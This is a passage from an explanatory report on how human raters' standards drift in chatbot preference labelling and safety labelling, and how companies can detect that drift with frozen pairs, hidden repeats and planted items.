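Here r_A and r_B are the qualities of the two responses in logits, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in logits into a probability. If A's quality is 2 and B's is 1, raters choose A 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 0.6 sees qualities of 1.4 and 0.4, but the difference is still 1, so the probability stays at 73%. A whole pool of raters can therefore become stricter together without changing the probabilities. The formula is the pass-or-fail Rasch model from the AP essays, with the rival response's quality in place of the item's difficulty and no severity term.

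The cancellation also hides improvements in the model. If every response improves by one logit, the differences between responses stay the same, and so do the choices. Labels on pairs from one model therefore can't show that a new version is better, so the company has to pair new responses with old ones.

Severity also affects preference labels whenever raters can make an absolute judgement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which raters could mark that neither response was valid. Nvidia excluded those labels, so a rater who became stricter would remove more pairs from the data. Severity about a single fault does not cancel out either, because a rater who becomes stricter about unsourced medical claims, for example, will penalise only the response that contains one.

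*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared scores with pairwise choices in experts' aesthetic judgements. When raters gave scores from 1 to 5, their averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise choices can't differ in these ways, and they brought the raters' rankings somewhat closer to the consensus. But raters still chose the option labelled A at different rates, from 53% to 70% of the time, and some never declared a tie while others did so for a quarter of the pairs.

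In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, once by scoring each response alone and once by choosing between the two. Annotators agreed with each other about equally in both formats, but the same person's two judgements of a pair matched only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the two judgements favoured opposite responses, and in the other 28% one format produced a tie and the other a preference. A company that switches from scores to choices partway through a project will therefore change many of its labels even if no rater drifts.

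### What does not cancel

A rater's idea of quality combines several things, such as length and accuracy, and gives each some weight. For a pair that differs in those two, a fuller model is:

log-odds of choosing A = *k* × (*w*₁ × extra length of A + *w*₂ × extra accuracy of A) + *b*

The weights (*w*), the rater's consistency (*k*), and the rater's habit of choosing whichever response comes first (*b*) can all drift. The *b* term is added when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second.

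Suppose A is one unit longer than B and one unit less accurate. The weights are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.2 for length, *k* is 1 and *b* is 0. The log-odds are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so raters choose A 43% of the time. Over the following months they come to like long answers more, and the weight on length rises to 0.6. The log-odds are now 0.1, so raters choose the less accurate response 52% of the time, although neither response has changed and no rater has become stricter or more lenient.

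Agreement between raters does not reveal the drift. Two raters would agree on this pair 51% of the time before the change and 50% after it. If the longer response were also one unit more accurate, their agreement would rise from 56% to 63%, because the new preference for length makes the choice easier.

| What drifts | Pair | Choices for A before | Choices for A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on length, from 0.2 to 0.6 | A one unit longer and one unit less accurate | 43% | 52% |
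| Consistency *k*, from 1 to 0.5 | A better by 1 logit | 73% | 62% |
| Habit of choosing the first response, from 0 to 0.4 | Equally good, A shown first | 50% | 60% |
| Threshold for a tie, from 0.2 to 0.8 | A better by 0.5 logits | 57%, with 9% ties | 43%, with 36% ties |

When raters become less consistent, the probability that they choose the better response moves towards 50%, but they still choose it most of the time. A change in how they weight different qualities is worse because it can reverse which response they prefer.

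The effect of the position habit depends on how the company orders the responses in each pair. If the order is random, the habit mostly adds noise. If the new model's response always comes first, a habit of 0.4 means raters choose it 60% of the time over an equally good response.

A lean towards one position is weak evidence of a habit, though. In Nvidia's data, raters preferred the second response on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%. Their helpfulness scores leaned the same way, by 39.3% to 33.9%, so the second responses may simply have been better. But the raters saw both responses while scoring, so the order could have affected the scores too. Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparison is cleaner because their annotators also scored each response alone. Those annotators preferred the first response by 43% to 37%, and they also gave the first responses higher scores when they saw them alone.

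The last row of the table assumes that a rater picks a side only when the difference seems large enough. If A is better by *d* logits and the threshold is *τ*, then:

P(A) = σ(*d* − *τ*) and P(B) = σ(−*d* − *τ*), with ties making up the rest

A company that counts only wins would see A's win rate fall from 57% to 43% and might conclude that the model had got worse. Counting each tie as half a win is much safer, since it gives 62% before and 61% after. Nvidia left out the tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice. This eliminates drift in the threshold for calling a tie, but raters then have to choose a response even when they see no difference.

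### Why there are few expert answers

Planted pairs with a known correct choice would reveal most of these changes, but many pairs don't have one. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of responses, with three experts on each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on only 57.8% of pairs. If a programme treated the majority's choice as correct, it would mark the experts' choices wrong about 14% of the time. The experts agreed most about law and least about the arts, so a planted set of only unanimous pairs would have too many legal questions.

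Even a unanimous choice has a narrower meaning than an expert's essay score. Lambert points out that the preferred response is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

The responses also change with each new version of the model, so by March raters may recognise January's planted pairs by their style. The other pairs may also have become harder to judge. If January's responses typically differ in quality by 1 logit, two steady raters agree on 61% of pairs. If both responses in March are good and differ by only 0.4, the same raters agree on 52%, and a company could easily mistake the drop for growing carelessness.

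### Clear-cut pairs and swapped orders

Some pairs have an obvious winner. For *HREF* (2024), a study of how well models follow instructions, raters had to judge at least nine of ten such pairs correctly before they could start. A rater who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance.

Clear-cut pairs planted throughout a project would catch raters who stop reading, but they are nearly useless for detecting a change in taste. If A is one unit longer but ten units less accurate, the increase in the weight on length raises the share choosing A from 0.8% to 1.2%. To test whether raters have come to reward length, a programme could plant pairs in which one response is a padded version of the other. Raters in the example would choose the padded version 55% of the time at first and 65% later. The guidelines can define the correct choice for these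 pairs, for instance by giving padding no value.

Showing raters the same pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, tests whether they tend to favour one position. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of chatbot evaluation, did this with a random 10% of its pairs and found human raters more than 90% consistent on average. This is good evidence that position had little effect in that study, but it covers only one project and doesn't measure change over time. To detect drift, a programme would need to repeat the test each month.

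Reported consistency also depends on how agreement is defined. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs in reversed order after a long delay, and every repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. This is a loose test, because two random ratings on that scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time. The raters were also judging how similar two responses were, not which was better. A stricter test in the same study used pairs of identical responses to check whether raters would recognise them.

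Short tests can also leave a careless rater undetected. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel the techniques in mathematical proofs are, raters saw 12 comparisons three times each. One rater spent a median of about seven seconds on material that should take 90 to 120 seconds to read, and made the same choice all three times on four of the 12 comparisons. Guessing would produce three such comparisons on average, and four or more 35% of the time. But an honest rater with an 80% chance of choosing the better response each time would produce four or fewer about 16% of the time, so the response time was the more useful warning in this case.

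*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check of rater consistency that needs no repeated comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Random choices across the three pairs break this rule a quarter of the time. The check saves labelling effort if the project already compares three or more responses to the same prompt, but it can miss drift because it measures consistency at one time. A rater whose weight on response length rises from 0.2 in January to 0.6 in March could obey the rule in both months.

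### Repeating a pair without telling the rater

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeats (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences for their reward model. This is a sensible precaution, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the repeats are weak evidence that strong preferences are more consistent.

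A rater who never changes can also produce a figure of 68%. Ignoring ties, a rater with a constant 80% chance of choosing A will make the same choice twice with a probability of:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A single consistency figure is therefore weak evidence of drift, and the direction of the changes is more useful. If a rater switches from the shorter response to the longer one on 20 repeats and the other way on 8, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the switches split 14 to 14, the rater is inconsistent but shows no sign of a new preference for longer responses.

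The timing of repeats matters as much as their number. In the October 2026 study of antithesis, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, each annotator switched between "legitimate" and "unsure" on 11 of 80 hidden repeats, which accounted for most of their changes. The researchers repeated items only within a batch, so the repeats had almost no chance of catching the rise in the second annotator's "annoying" labels from one batch to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, they would have needed to repeat about 285 items from the first batch in the second, assuming that 9% of labels moved into or out of "annoying", as the first annotator's did.

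A later session suggests that the two annotators moved in opposite directions. On new examples from 2026 papers, the first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The first annotator had reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and the rise is about two standard errors. But the examples were different and were mixed with text written by language models, so this is weaker evidence than repeated examples would have given. The annotators were also labeling single sentences, but repeating examples works for pairs too, as long as the rater's second choice comes weeks or months after the first.

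### Inconsistent is not the same as drifting

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. Some people had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and the average difference was 35. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

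The researchers then judged the probable cause of each case:

| Probable cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference, as with the greeting | 25 |
| A preference formed on the spot, which depended on what the person noticed | 14 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 |
| A real preference that had not settled | 1 |

By this count, only one of the 44 cases involved a truly unstable preference. The classification depends on the researchers' reading of each case, since the scores alone aren't enough to tell a person with no opinion from one who wasn't paying attention. These cases also don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences.

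In their second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, again out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of nearly the same request. Less consistent raters also tended to find prompts less harmful. Removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which raises the more general question of whose ratings a company should keep.

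The link between inconsistency and leniency may come partly from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole range. If so, removing inconsistent raters could remove people who draw finer distinctions, along with those who answer carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

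Neither result measures drift over months. The PRISM cases are sorted by probable cause, which doesn't show whether people's scores rose or fell over time. The PluriHarms analysis compares similar prompts, not the same prompt on two dates. A person who wavers between 40 and 70 all year would look inconsistent without drifting, while one who moved steadily from 70 to 40 would look consistent if they rated similar prompts alike in any given week. Both datasets also use scores, so they lack the protection from rater severity that pairwise choices provide.

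### Freezing a set of pairs

The most direct test of drift is to store a set of pairs and have raters judge it in every period. This is trend rescoring applied to preferences. In an early example, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), crowd workers relabelled a random sample of 500 argument pairs a few months after the main project. The researchers kept the task and the data-cleaning rules the same, because otherwise a change in the labels might not have come from the raters.

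Changes in rater severity affect choices between two responses less than they affect ratings of single responses. Raters who have grown used to better chatbots may find all of January's responses poor, but they would judge both responses in a pair more harshly. If their choices change anyway, the cause is probably something other than severity.

The total number of choices for A can still hide the change. Suppose that in half the frozen pairs A is longer and less accurate, and in the other half B is. When the weight on length rises, choices for A go up in the first half and down in the second, and the total stays at 50%. The company should instead count how often raters choose the longer response, which rises from 43% to 52%. For several qualities at once, it can estimate the weights separately for each period:

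log-odds of choosing A in period *t* = *w*₁ₜ × extra length of A + *w*₂ₜ × extra accuracy of A + *b*ₜ

If the pairs stay the same, a change in a weight suggests that the raters have changed. The same raters' taste may have shifted, or different people may be doing the rating, so the company still needs to know who made each choice. It also needs to measure accuracy by the same rule every time. If it asks its current raters how accurate each response is, drift in those ratings will distort the weights.

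The test is practical for a whole pool. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 43% to 52%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 310 independent choices in each period. Forty raters could supply these by judging eight frozen pairs each. A single rater would have to judge all 310, which would take a lot of paid time and make the old pairs easy to recognise.

A change in raters' weights shows up best in close pairs and barely affects choices between obvious ones. But if the company picks pairs because raters split evenly on them in January, or because A won, the selection itself will make the March results look different even if the raters haven't changed, as it did with old essays and harmful labels. It is safer to select pairs by their content, or to compare the March choices with a second set of January choices.

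Exam researchers also compare old and new work directly. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* (2022) describes judges who receive scripts from the current year and a benchmark year and decide which are better. A company could similarly have raters compare new chatbot responses with a frozen set of old ones. This shows progress even when raters have become harsher or more lenient, but a new preference for longer answers can still distort the result. If the new model writes longer answers, the company also needs frozen pairs to measure how much of the apparent progress comes from the change in raters' preferences.

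### What the reward model learns

A reward model learns from preference labels by giving each response a score *r* and adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each label, the usual training method reduces:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The formula has no term for the date. Suppose half the labels on the example pair come from January, when raters chose A 43% of the time, and half from March, when they chose it 52% of the time. A well-fitted reward model learns a probability of about 47.5%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.4 on length. This matches neither month's raters. Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to either month's rate.

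*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) makes a similar point about direct preference optimization, a method that trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. Standard methods assume that preferences don't change, so they treat any change as random noise in the labels. The paper proposes a version of direct preference optimization that allows for change over time. Such methods suit a company whose users' preferences have changed. If the raters have instead drifted from the intended standard, giving more weight to recent labels would make the result worse, so the company first has to find out which has happened.

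Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a shared bias through the later stages of training. Let *f* be the share of labels that raters give under the biasing condition, and *δ* the amount by which it shifts their probability of choosing A. The average probability becomes:

new probability = old probability + *f* × *δ*

If the probability of choosing one response rises by 15 percentage points for 20% of labels, the average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53. To match it, the reward model has to raise that response's score relative to the other's by log(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12.

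The company then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If *λ* is the strength of the penalty, then at the ideal end of training the odds of producing A instead of B are multiplied by:

e^(change in reward difference ÷ *λ*)

With a weak penalty of 0.1, a reward change of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. The 0.4 change from the preference for length in the earlier example would multiply them by about 55. A penalty of 1 would reduce these factors to 1.13 and 1.5. Real training doesn't reach the optimum this calculation assumes, and a reward model fitted to many pairs won't match each one exactly. The calculation shows how a small bias can grow, but nobody has measured that growth this way in a deployed chatbot.

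Evidence from real models is mixed. The antithesis study found that raters in preference datasets, and several open reward models, favour responses containing phrases such as "rather than". Commercial chatbots use the phrase heavily. But when the researchers compared three training stages of the open model Tülu 3, they found no increase in its use after the stage that uses preference labels, so a preference in the labels doesn't always carry over to the model. The study also concerns a lasting preference and has no data on whether raters acquired it over time.

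Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show why a large workforce offers less protection than it seems to. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a set of instructions may make related errors. If groups of *n* raters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, the number of raters should be divided by:

1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the company's estimates much less precise than you would expect from the number of raters, but it doesn't change the size of the bias. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

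### Could distress change what people prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed this account for an untested hypothesis that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge emotions, validate unconditionally, and delay practical advice. The strain might come from upsetting conversations in the preference work itself or from earlier shifts spent labelling violent and abusive material.

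Researchers and journalists have documented distress, high workloads and poor support among content moderators and safety labellers. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot responses, and public sources don't show how many people do both kinds of work. None of this evidence shows that strain changes raters' preferences in the proposed direction. Tired or distressed raters might equally come to prefer short, blunt answers.

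The clearest prediction is that the preference for validating responses grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires company records of what each rater saw, their workload and their breaks, which public preference datasets usually lack. Other proposed tests use finished chatbots, such as checking whether unusual warmth appears mainly in conversations about loss or crisis. Those tests are weaker because a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose.

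A better test would use frozen pairs of responses that give the same advice, one with strong emotional validation and one without. A company could have raters judge these pairs before and after several weeks of work. It would randomly assign some raters to distressing conversations during that time, with proper support, and others to neutral ones. If only the raters given distressing conversations moved towards validation in their choices, that would support the hypothesis. If both groups moved equally, experience or a change in instructions would be a more likely cause.

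### What developers have published

Little is public about how AI companies check their preference raters, and even less about how they check them over time. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of chatbot training. As of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Lambert also says that teams expect to discard more of the data from the first weeks of a contract than from later weeks. Discarding early data deals with raters who are still learning the task, but it does not check whether their standard changes later.

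Nvidia has disclosed more than most about how it collects and filters preference labels. Its vendor, Scale AI, had three to five people judge each pair on a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. Nvidia then averaged the three most similar labels for each pair. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three labels were far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to no preference. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 in the raw labels to 0.878 in the final 7,118 pairs.

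Much of that rise is automatic, because discarding the labels that differ most will always increase agreement. The procedure probably removes many careless errors. It could do harm when most raters drift together, as could weighting raters by their agreement. It also removes many of the close pairs, where a change in how raters weigh different qualities shows up most clearly. A company that filters its training data this way should keep the raw labels for monitoring. Nvidia does not mention hidden repeats, frozen pairs or any comparison of early and late work in its account of how it collected and filtered the labels.

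No leading developer appears to have published figures showing how its raters' preferences changed over several months, though vendors and training teams may check this privately. Outsiders can't measure these changes from the available data. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or dates that such an analysis needs.

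Publishing this kind of data is feasible. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' conversations, includes 749 texts that annotators labelled at both the beginning and the end of the project so that researchers can study changes over time. Each record identifies the annotator and gives both sets of labels. The labels apply to single texts, but a developer could release frozen preference pairs in the same form, with coded identities instead of raters' names.

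## Safety labels: severity, rare harms and changing policies

Safety labels are more sensitive to rater severity than preference labels are, because a rater judges each response on its own against a written harm policy, as a reader judges an essay against a rubric. If a typical rater has a 50% chance of flagging a borderline response, a rater who is 0.6 logits stricter has a 65% chance. The Rasch model used for the AP essays applies almost unchanged. Harmfulness replaces essay quality, and severity raises the chance of a flag instead of lowering the chance of a pass.

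### Harm ratings on a Rasch scale

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a good example of a connected design outside exams. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 American crowd workers rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Each worker rated 26 comments. Twenty were new, each sent to four workers, and the other six came from a shared reference set that linked all the workers. Every worker also saw comments from across the whole range, so nobody could look strict just because they had received more hateful comments.

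The model placed every comment on one scale, from supportive to genocidal, with a reliability of 94%. About 94% of the variation in the estimated scores therefore reflects real differences between comments, and the rest is estimation error. The estimates of rater severity also had a reliability of 94%, so the raters did differ in strictness. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics to find and remove raters whose answers looked careless.

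Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on this human scale. They had the models answer the same ten questions about 70 reference comments, and fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people. Their severity scale runs opposite to the one used here, with higher values for raters who are slower to flag. With the sign reversed, the models' severities ranged from 0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to 1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, and all nine were stricter than the median human. When GPT-5.4 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, Llama would choose the more hateful one about 75% of the time.

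Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less strict (a correlation of 0.52). A company that upgrades its automated judge might therefore see fewer flags even if the content hasn't changed. But models from the same provider differed widely, so the company would have to measure the effect of each upgrade.

A single severity estimate per model also misses a lot of variation. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both humans and models agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of models called it genocidal. Severity also depended on the group a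 comment targeted. All nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally less likely to flag comments about gay people.

When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answer. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing it fell by a factor of 1.84 (0.61 logits), about the size of the drift in the AP example. Agreement between the models would not reveal such problems. Their ratings of violence agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.76), yet the thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order, so some middle answers were never the most likely choice for any comment.

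Low agreement can be equally misleading. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), vets and veterinary students rated 4,068 claims from chatbot answers about animal medicine. Three raters scored each claim from 1 to 5 for how much harm could follow if it was wrong and a vet acted on it. Alpha was only 0.47, which many projects would treat as a sign of careless work. But the fit statistics for every rater were close to 1, the value the model predicts. Each rater was consistent, but they used the scale differently, with one clear outlier and one other rater whose thresholds were out of order. Most raters' overall severities were close together, but the reliability of the rater estimates was still 0.99 because roughly 800 scores per rater let the model measure small differences precisely.

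None of these studies follows raters over a long period. The hate speech workers typically took 49 minutes to finish, and the project lasted under six weeks. The project's reference comments could show whether workers recruited in September were stricter than those recruited in August, but not whether any one person had changed. Sachdeva and Boudol collected one answer per model for each comment, and the veterinary analysis has no term for time. These studies are good evidence that harm ratings contain stable differences in severity that a model can estimate, but they do not measure how quickly those differences change.

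### When harm becomes rare

A cause of drift particular to work like safety labelling is that raters see fewer harmful responses as a chatbot improves, and this can change what they count as harmful.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, eventually reducing them from half of all dots to 6%. By the end, those participants were calling dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The other participants' judgments had not changed. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them to be. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

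The last of the seven studies is the closest to safety labelling. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that judgements of what counts as mental illness widened in the same way, though the effects were small.

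Research on visual search suggests the opposite. In these experiments, people look for a target such as a weapon in a baggage scan or a tumour in an X-ray. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Miss rates in such studies can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the combined estimate may be too high, but the direction of the effect is consistent.

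The two effects would produce opposite errors in a safety team's figures. In the trend-rescoring example, the January raters labelled 8% of responses as harmful when 5% were, because they flagged 84% of harmful responses and 4% of harmless ones. By March, the true share had halved to 2.5%. Suppose that each response gives the rater an impression of harmfulness with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater flags the response if that impression exceeds a threshold. The table shows what happens to 10,000 March responses if the threshold moves by a quarter of a standard deviation.

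| Raters in March | Harmful responses flagged, of 250 | Harmless responses flagged, of 9,750 | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unchanged | 210 | 390 | 6.0% |
| Lower threshold, as with the dots | 223 | 651 | 8.7% |
| Higher threshold, as in visual search | 193 | 221 | 4.1% |

If the raters' idea of harm widens, the share of responses they label harmful rises slightly, and the company concludes that months of safety work achieved nothing. If their idea of harm narrows, that share falls by about half, which happens to match the true improvement, but the raters now miss 23% of harmful responses instead of 16%.

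Bad labels can therefore produce a correct trend or a correct total. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the language model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was the correct share, but missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. A company needs to track misses and false alarms separately.

### Why the direction depends on feedback

Participants in the dot experiments got no feedback, while many of the search experiments gave feedback after every answer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this explains the difference in results. Participants judged coloured dots both with and without feedback, and after 200 trials in each condition the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. After the drop, participants became less willing to call a dot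 blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust to whatever they can monitor. The January raters in the example show how this could work. If half of 1,000 responses were harmful, those raters would miss 80 and wrongly flag 20, so feedback would mostly push them to flag more. If only 5% were harmful, they would miss 8 and wrongly flag 38, so feedback would mostly push them to flag less. Without feedback, they would know only that the share of responses they flagged had fallen from 44% to 8%, and they might start to worry that they were missing harmful ones.

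Withholding feedback doesn't always widen the category, though. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the usual bias towards "no target" disappeared without feedback, but no clear opposite bias appeared. The blood cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, included experts and novices. Experience may matter in other tasks. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became less likely to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more likely to report one.

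More feedback may not help either. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how well security professionals detect fake identity documents, found that explicit feedback contributed to their errors when fakes were rare. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used shapes instead of dots, people who had already done the version with feedback remained cautious after the feedback stopped, and their category did not widen.

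### How planted items change what raters see

A company that plants harmful responses to check its raters also changes how common harm appears to them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on a commercial labelling platform, where 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were planted, with known answers and immediate feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images and in either 20% or 50% of the planted ones.

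When 20% of the planted images were positive, individual raters missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half were positive, misses fell and false alarms rose, although the unlabelled images were the same. The difference carried over to image classifiers trained on the labels. When raters gave yes-or-no answers and 20% of the planted images were positive, the combined labels of nine raters missed 28% of cancerous cells, and classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

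Adding raters doesn't reliably solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that the paper reanalyses, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of images showed them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting increases misses when each rater is more likely to miss an item than to catch it. For example, if each rater independently has a 60% chance of missing a harmful response, a majority of seven will miss it 71% of the time.

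Asking for probabilities gave the platform more to work with. Epping and colleagues corrected these with a formula whose two constants, α and β, they estimated from the planted images:

log-odds after correction = α × log-odds before correction + β

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.85, an average judgement of 30% becomes 50%. When 20% of the planted images were positive, correcting each rater separately raised individual misses to around 60%. Averaging nine raters' judgements and then correcting the average reduced misses in the combined labels to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. This correction depends on the planted images resembling the live ones, and it must be re-estimated if the raters' threshold moves.

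Safety teams usually plant far fewer than a third of responses, but even a small share can matter when harm is rare. If a share *s* of the work is planted and a share *g* of the planted responses is harmful, raters see this share of harmful responses:

share seen = (1 − *s*) × π + *s* × *g*

Here π is the harmful share of the live responses. If π is 2.5%, and 5% of the work is planted with half of it harmful, raters see about 4.9% harmful responses, nearly twice the live share. Starting to plant responses midway through a project could therefore change the standard the company wanted to measure. A company could also use planted responses to keep the share steady. If the live share fell from 5% to 2.5%, raising the harmful share of the planted responses from 5% to about 52% would keep the share raters see at 5%.

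It is uncertain whether this would keep safety raters' standards steady. Epping and colleagues mention content policy violations as another kind of rare event, but their experiment used images of blood cells, and raters immediately learned the right answer for each planted image. Testing programmes, by contrast, usually plant validity responses without immediate feedback. No published experiment appears to have varied how often content moderators or AI safety raters see harm and then measured their standards, so even the direction of the effect on them is unknown.

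A company could easily test this by randomly assigning raters to queues with many or few planted harmful responses and mixing the same borderline responses into both. If one group flagged 50% of the borderline responses and the other flagged 60%, a two-sided test would need about 385 independent judgements per group to detect the difference. The company could also vary whether raters get immediate feedback, to see whether that matters too.

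### Separating a new policy from drift

A policy change is easier to deal with than a change in prevalence because the company knows when it happened. With each label, the company should record the version of the guidelines the rater was using, including any clarifications. If a trainer tells raters in a group chat to ignore slurs in quotations, that changes the policy, even if nobody edits the document. When the rater is a language model, the version should include the order of the questions, because reversing it changed some models' answers substantially in *Rating the Raters*.

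The planted responses need new expert labels whenever the policy changes. Suppose a new policy allows a chatbot to repeat a slur that the user typed first. Of 100 planted responses, 50 were harmful under the old policy, and 19 of those are acceptable under the new one. If the company keeps the old labels, a rater who applies the new policy perfectly will agree with only 81 of the 100 and will look too lenient. Supervisors might then retrain the rater to follow the old policy.

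Raters can judge the same set of responses under both versions of the policy to measure how much of a change in labels comes from the policy. In this invented example, the set is a random sample of 1,000 responses from January.

| When and how raters judged the same 1,000 responses | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| January, old policy | 80 |
| March, old policy | 68 |
| March, new policy | 50 |

A change in the raters, or in the mix of raters, accounts for the fall from 80 to 68, and the new policy accounts for the fall from 68 to 50. If the company compared only the first and last figures, it would attribute all 30 lost flags to whichever explanation it already believed.

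The middle figure is hard to collect after everyone has switched. Raters who have applied the new rule for weeks may not be able to go back to the old one, just as some of Lyu and colleagues' participants stayed cautious after the feedback stopped. It is better to introduce the new policy in stages. The company can train a random half of its raters first and have both halves judge the shared set in the same week. This also requires fewer labels, since no rater has to judge the set twice.

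During development, a company can avoid the problem by discarding the affected labels. Kartáč and colleagues revised their guidelines during a pilot and kept all the pilot responses out of the main dataset. Discarding them works for a pilot with 107 claims, but a company with a year of labels has to relabel a sample and estimate the effect of the change.

A new policy can also cause drift. If it exempts many responses that raters used to flag, they will suddenly see fewer violations. Without feedback, they might start to flag borderline responses that neither version of the policy prohibits. A check in the first week would miss this gradual change, so the company should repeat the shared set a month or two later.

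### Error or perspective?

All these corrections assume that each item has one right label, which people can reasonably dispute when the label concerns safety. A woman who has received threats online may recognise one that other raters miss, and a religious rater may find an image offensive for reasons the policy's writers never considered. If the company adjusts these raters' labels towards the average, it removes the information it hired them to provide. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), which had crowd workers rate online comments, cautions that no combined label will suit every demographic group.

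A company may want raters to apply its policy, or it may want to learn what different people find harmful. Raters' own opinions are relevant only to the second purpose. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of rating. In one dataset, trained raters used guidelines to mark AI-generated images as safe or unsafe, while crowd workers scored the same images from 0 to 4 according to their own views. The researchers grouped the crowd workers by ethnicity, age and gender.

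One of their measures starts from a simple quantity for each score *s*:

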